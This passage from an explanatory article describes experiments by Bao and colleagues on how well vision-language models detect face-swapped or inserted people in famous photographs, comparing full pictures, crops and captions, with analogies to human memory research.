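In a further test, the researchers cut out the original and replacement faces from 119 pairs of pictures and asked about each, "Is this [name]?" Kimi-K3 accepted the original and rejected the replacement in 55 pairs, yet it judged 35 of those 55 full pictures with replacement faces (63.6 percent) authentic. Gemini told the faces apart in 81 pairs and judged 29.6 percent of the corresponding full pictures authentic. An inability to tell the faces apart doesn't explain these errors.

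Kimi-K3's errors also cannot all come from reporting the person it remembers. In its answers about the 55 pictures, it named the missing person only 17 times, so at least 18 of its 35 "authentic" verdicts did not include the name. In the Truman picture, for example, Kimi-K3 noticed the wrong face but found an innocent explanation for it. It wrote that the man was not Truman and was "likely a broadcaster or commentator" posing with the newspaper, and it called the photograph real. Yet when asked who was in the same picture, it said Truman.

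The wording of the questions may also matter, because "Is this Truman?" names a person to check for, while a question about whether a photograph is real doesn't. Asking "Is this Truman?" about the full picture would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the familiar scene.

Kimi-K3 correctly called 70.5 percent of the pictures fake when the new face belonged to another celebrity, compared with 30.3 percent when the face was invented. A model can recognize a second celebrity as the wrong person, but with an invented face it can only detect that the expected person is missing.

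### Cropping out the famous scene

Bao and colleagues suspect that recognizing a famous scene makes a model less likely to check it. To test this, they used 145 pictures with a famous person inserted away from the main figures, like Orwell among the photographers. They showed the models each full picture and a crop that kept the inserted person and nearby figures but removed the recognizable composition. They also showed both versions with a caption giving the true event and date. The table gives the share of knowledge-grounded verdicts.

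| Model | Full picture | Full picture with caption | Crop | Crop with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 35.2% | 33.1% | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 14.5% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 16.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.4% | 2.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 20.0% | 15.2% |

The caption gave the models the date they needed to rule out the inserted person, but it didn't help them with the full picture. Twenty-one models recognized at least half of the scenes and caught at least a tenth of the forgeries in the full pictures. All 21 gave more knowledge-grounded verdicts on the captioned crop than on the full picture.

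Some models also called more genuine pictures fake when shown crops without captions. Kimi-K3 did so for about 43 percent of genuine crops, compared with 7 percent of genuine full pictures. With a caption, the figure for crops fell to about 14 percent. Bao and colleagues therefore compare balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on forged and genuine pictures. Balanced accuracy was 10.2 points higher with the captioned crop than with the full picture for Kimi-K3, but only 0.2 points higher for Gemini.

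Cropping hides the famous scene, but it also leaves fewer people to check and makes the inserted person a larger part of the picture. Bao and colleagues point out that 11 models that recognized fewer than half of the scenes barely improved with the same crops. But those models gave almost no knowledge-grounded verdicts in any condition, so they may have been unable to identify the inserted people. A better control would insert the same people into little-known photographs and crop those in the same way. If the models improved just as much, the famous scene wouldn't be the cause of the improvement.

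### Missing details and unused knowledge

Most of the students in Madrid failed to draw the gate with five openings, and fewer than half chose the picture that showed five. They seem not to have had this detail in memory, and they had no picture of the gate to check while drawing. Kimi-K3 was given each photograph and could often name the person who belonged in it. It had encoded the usual version of the image, but it either reported that version instead of what the photograph showed or failed to use it to question the photograph.

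The two failures need different remedies. A minute of deliberate study helped people recall a coin because it supplied details they lacked. A model that has already encoded a photograph well may need to compare the altered version with the original more carefully, and further exposure to the original might even make it more likely to treat the altered version as unchanged. Across the models that recognized at least half of the scenes, the odds of detecting an altered person were about a third lower in recognized scenes than in unrecognized ones. But Bao and colleagues didn't count how often each photograph occurred in the models' training data, so their results can't show how these errors change with exposure.

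People can also miss changes to a picture. Montoro and Ruiz describe an experiment by Rosielle and Scaggs in which people rarely noticed large changes to photographs of their own campus, such as the removal of a prominent building. This looks much like a model accepting a replaced face, but the people may never have stored what the building looked like or where it stood. Finding out would require testing their memory of the building separately.

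People and models can get similar recognition scores through different processes. In one human experiment that Orhan repeated with Image GPT, people recognized 93 percent of studied pictures when the alternative showed a different kind of object, but 83 percent when both pictures came from a category in which they had studied 16 examples. The models showed no clear effect of this kind, even after enough exposures to score well, so they probably weren't using categories the way people do.

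Bao and colleagues use the name "Mandela effect" only as an analogy and don't claim that people and models share a mechanism. They recorded the models' answers but didn't examine their hidden states, so they can't show whether a remembered scene overrides the visible face inside the network or the network detects the mismatch but its confidence doesn't fall.
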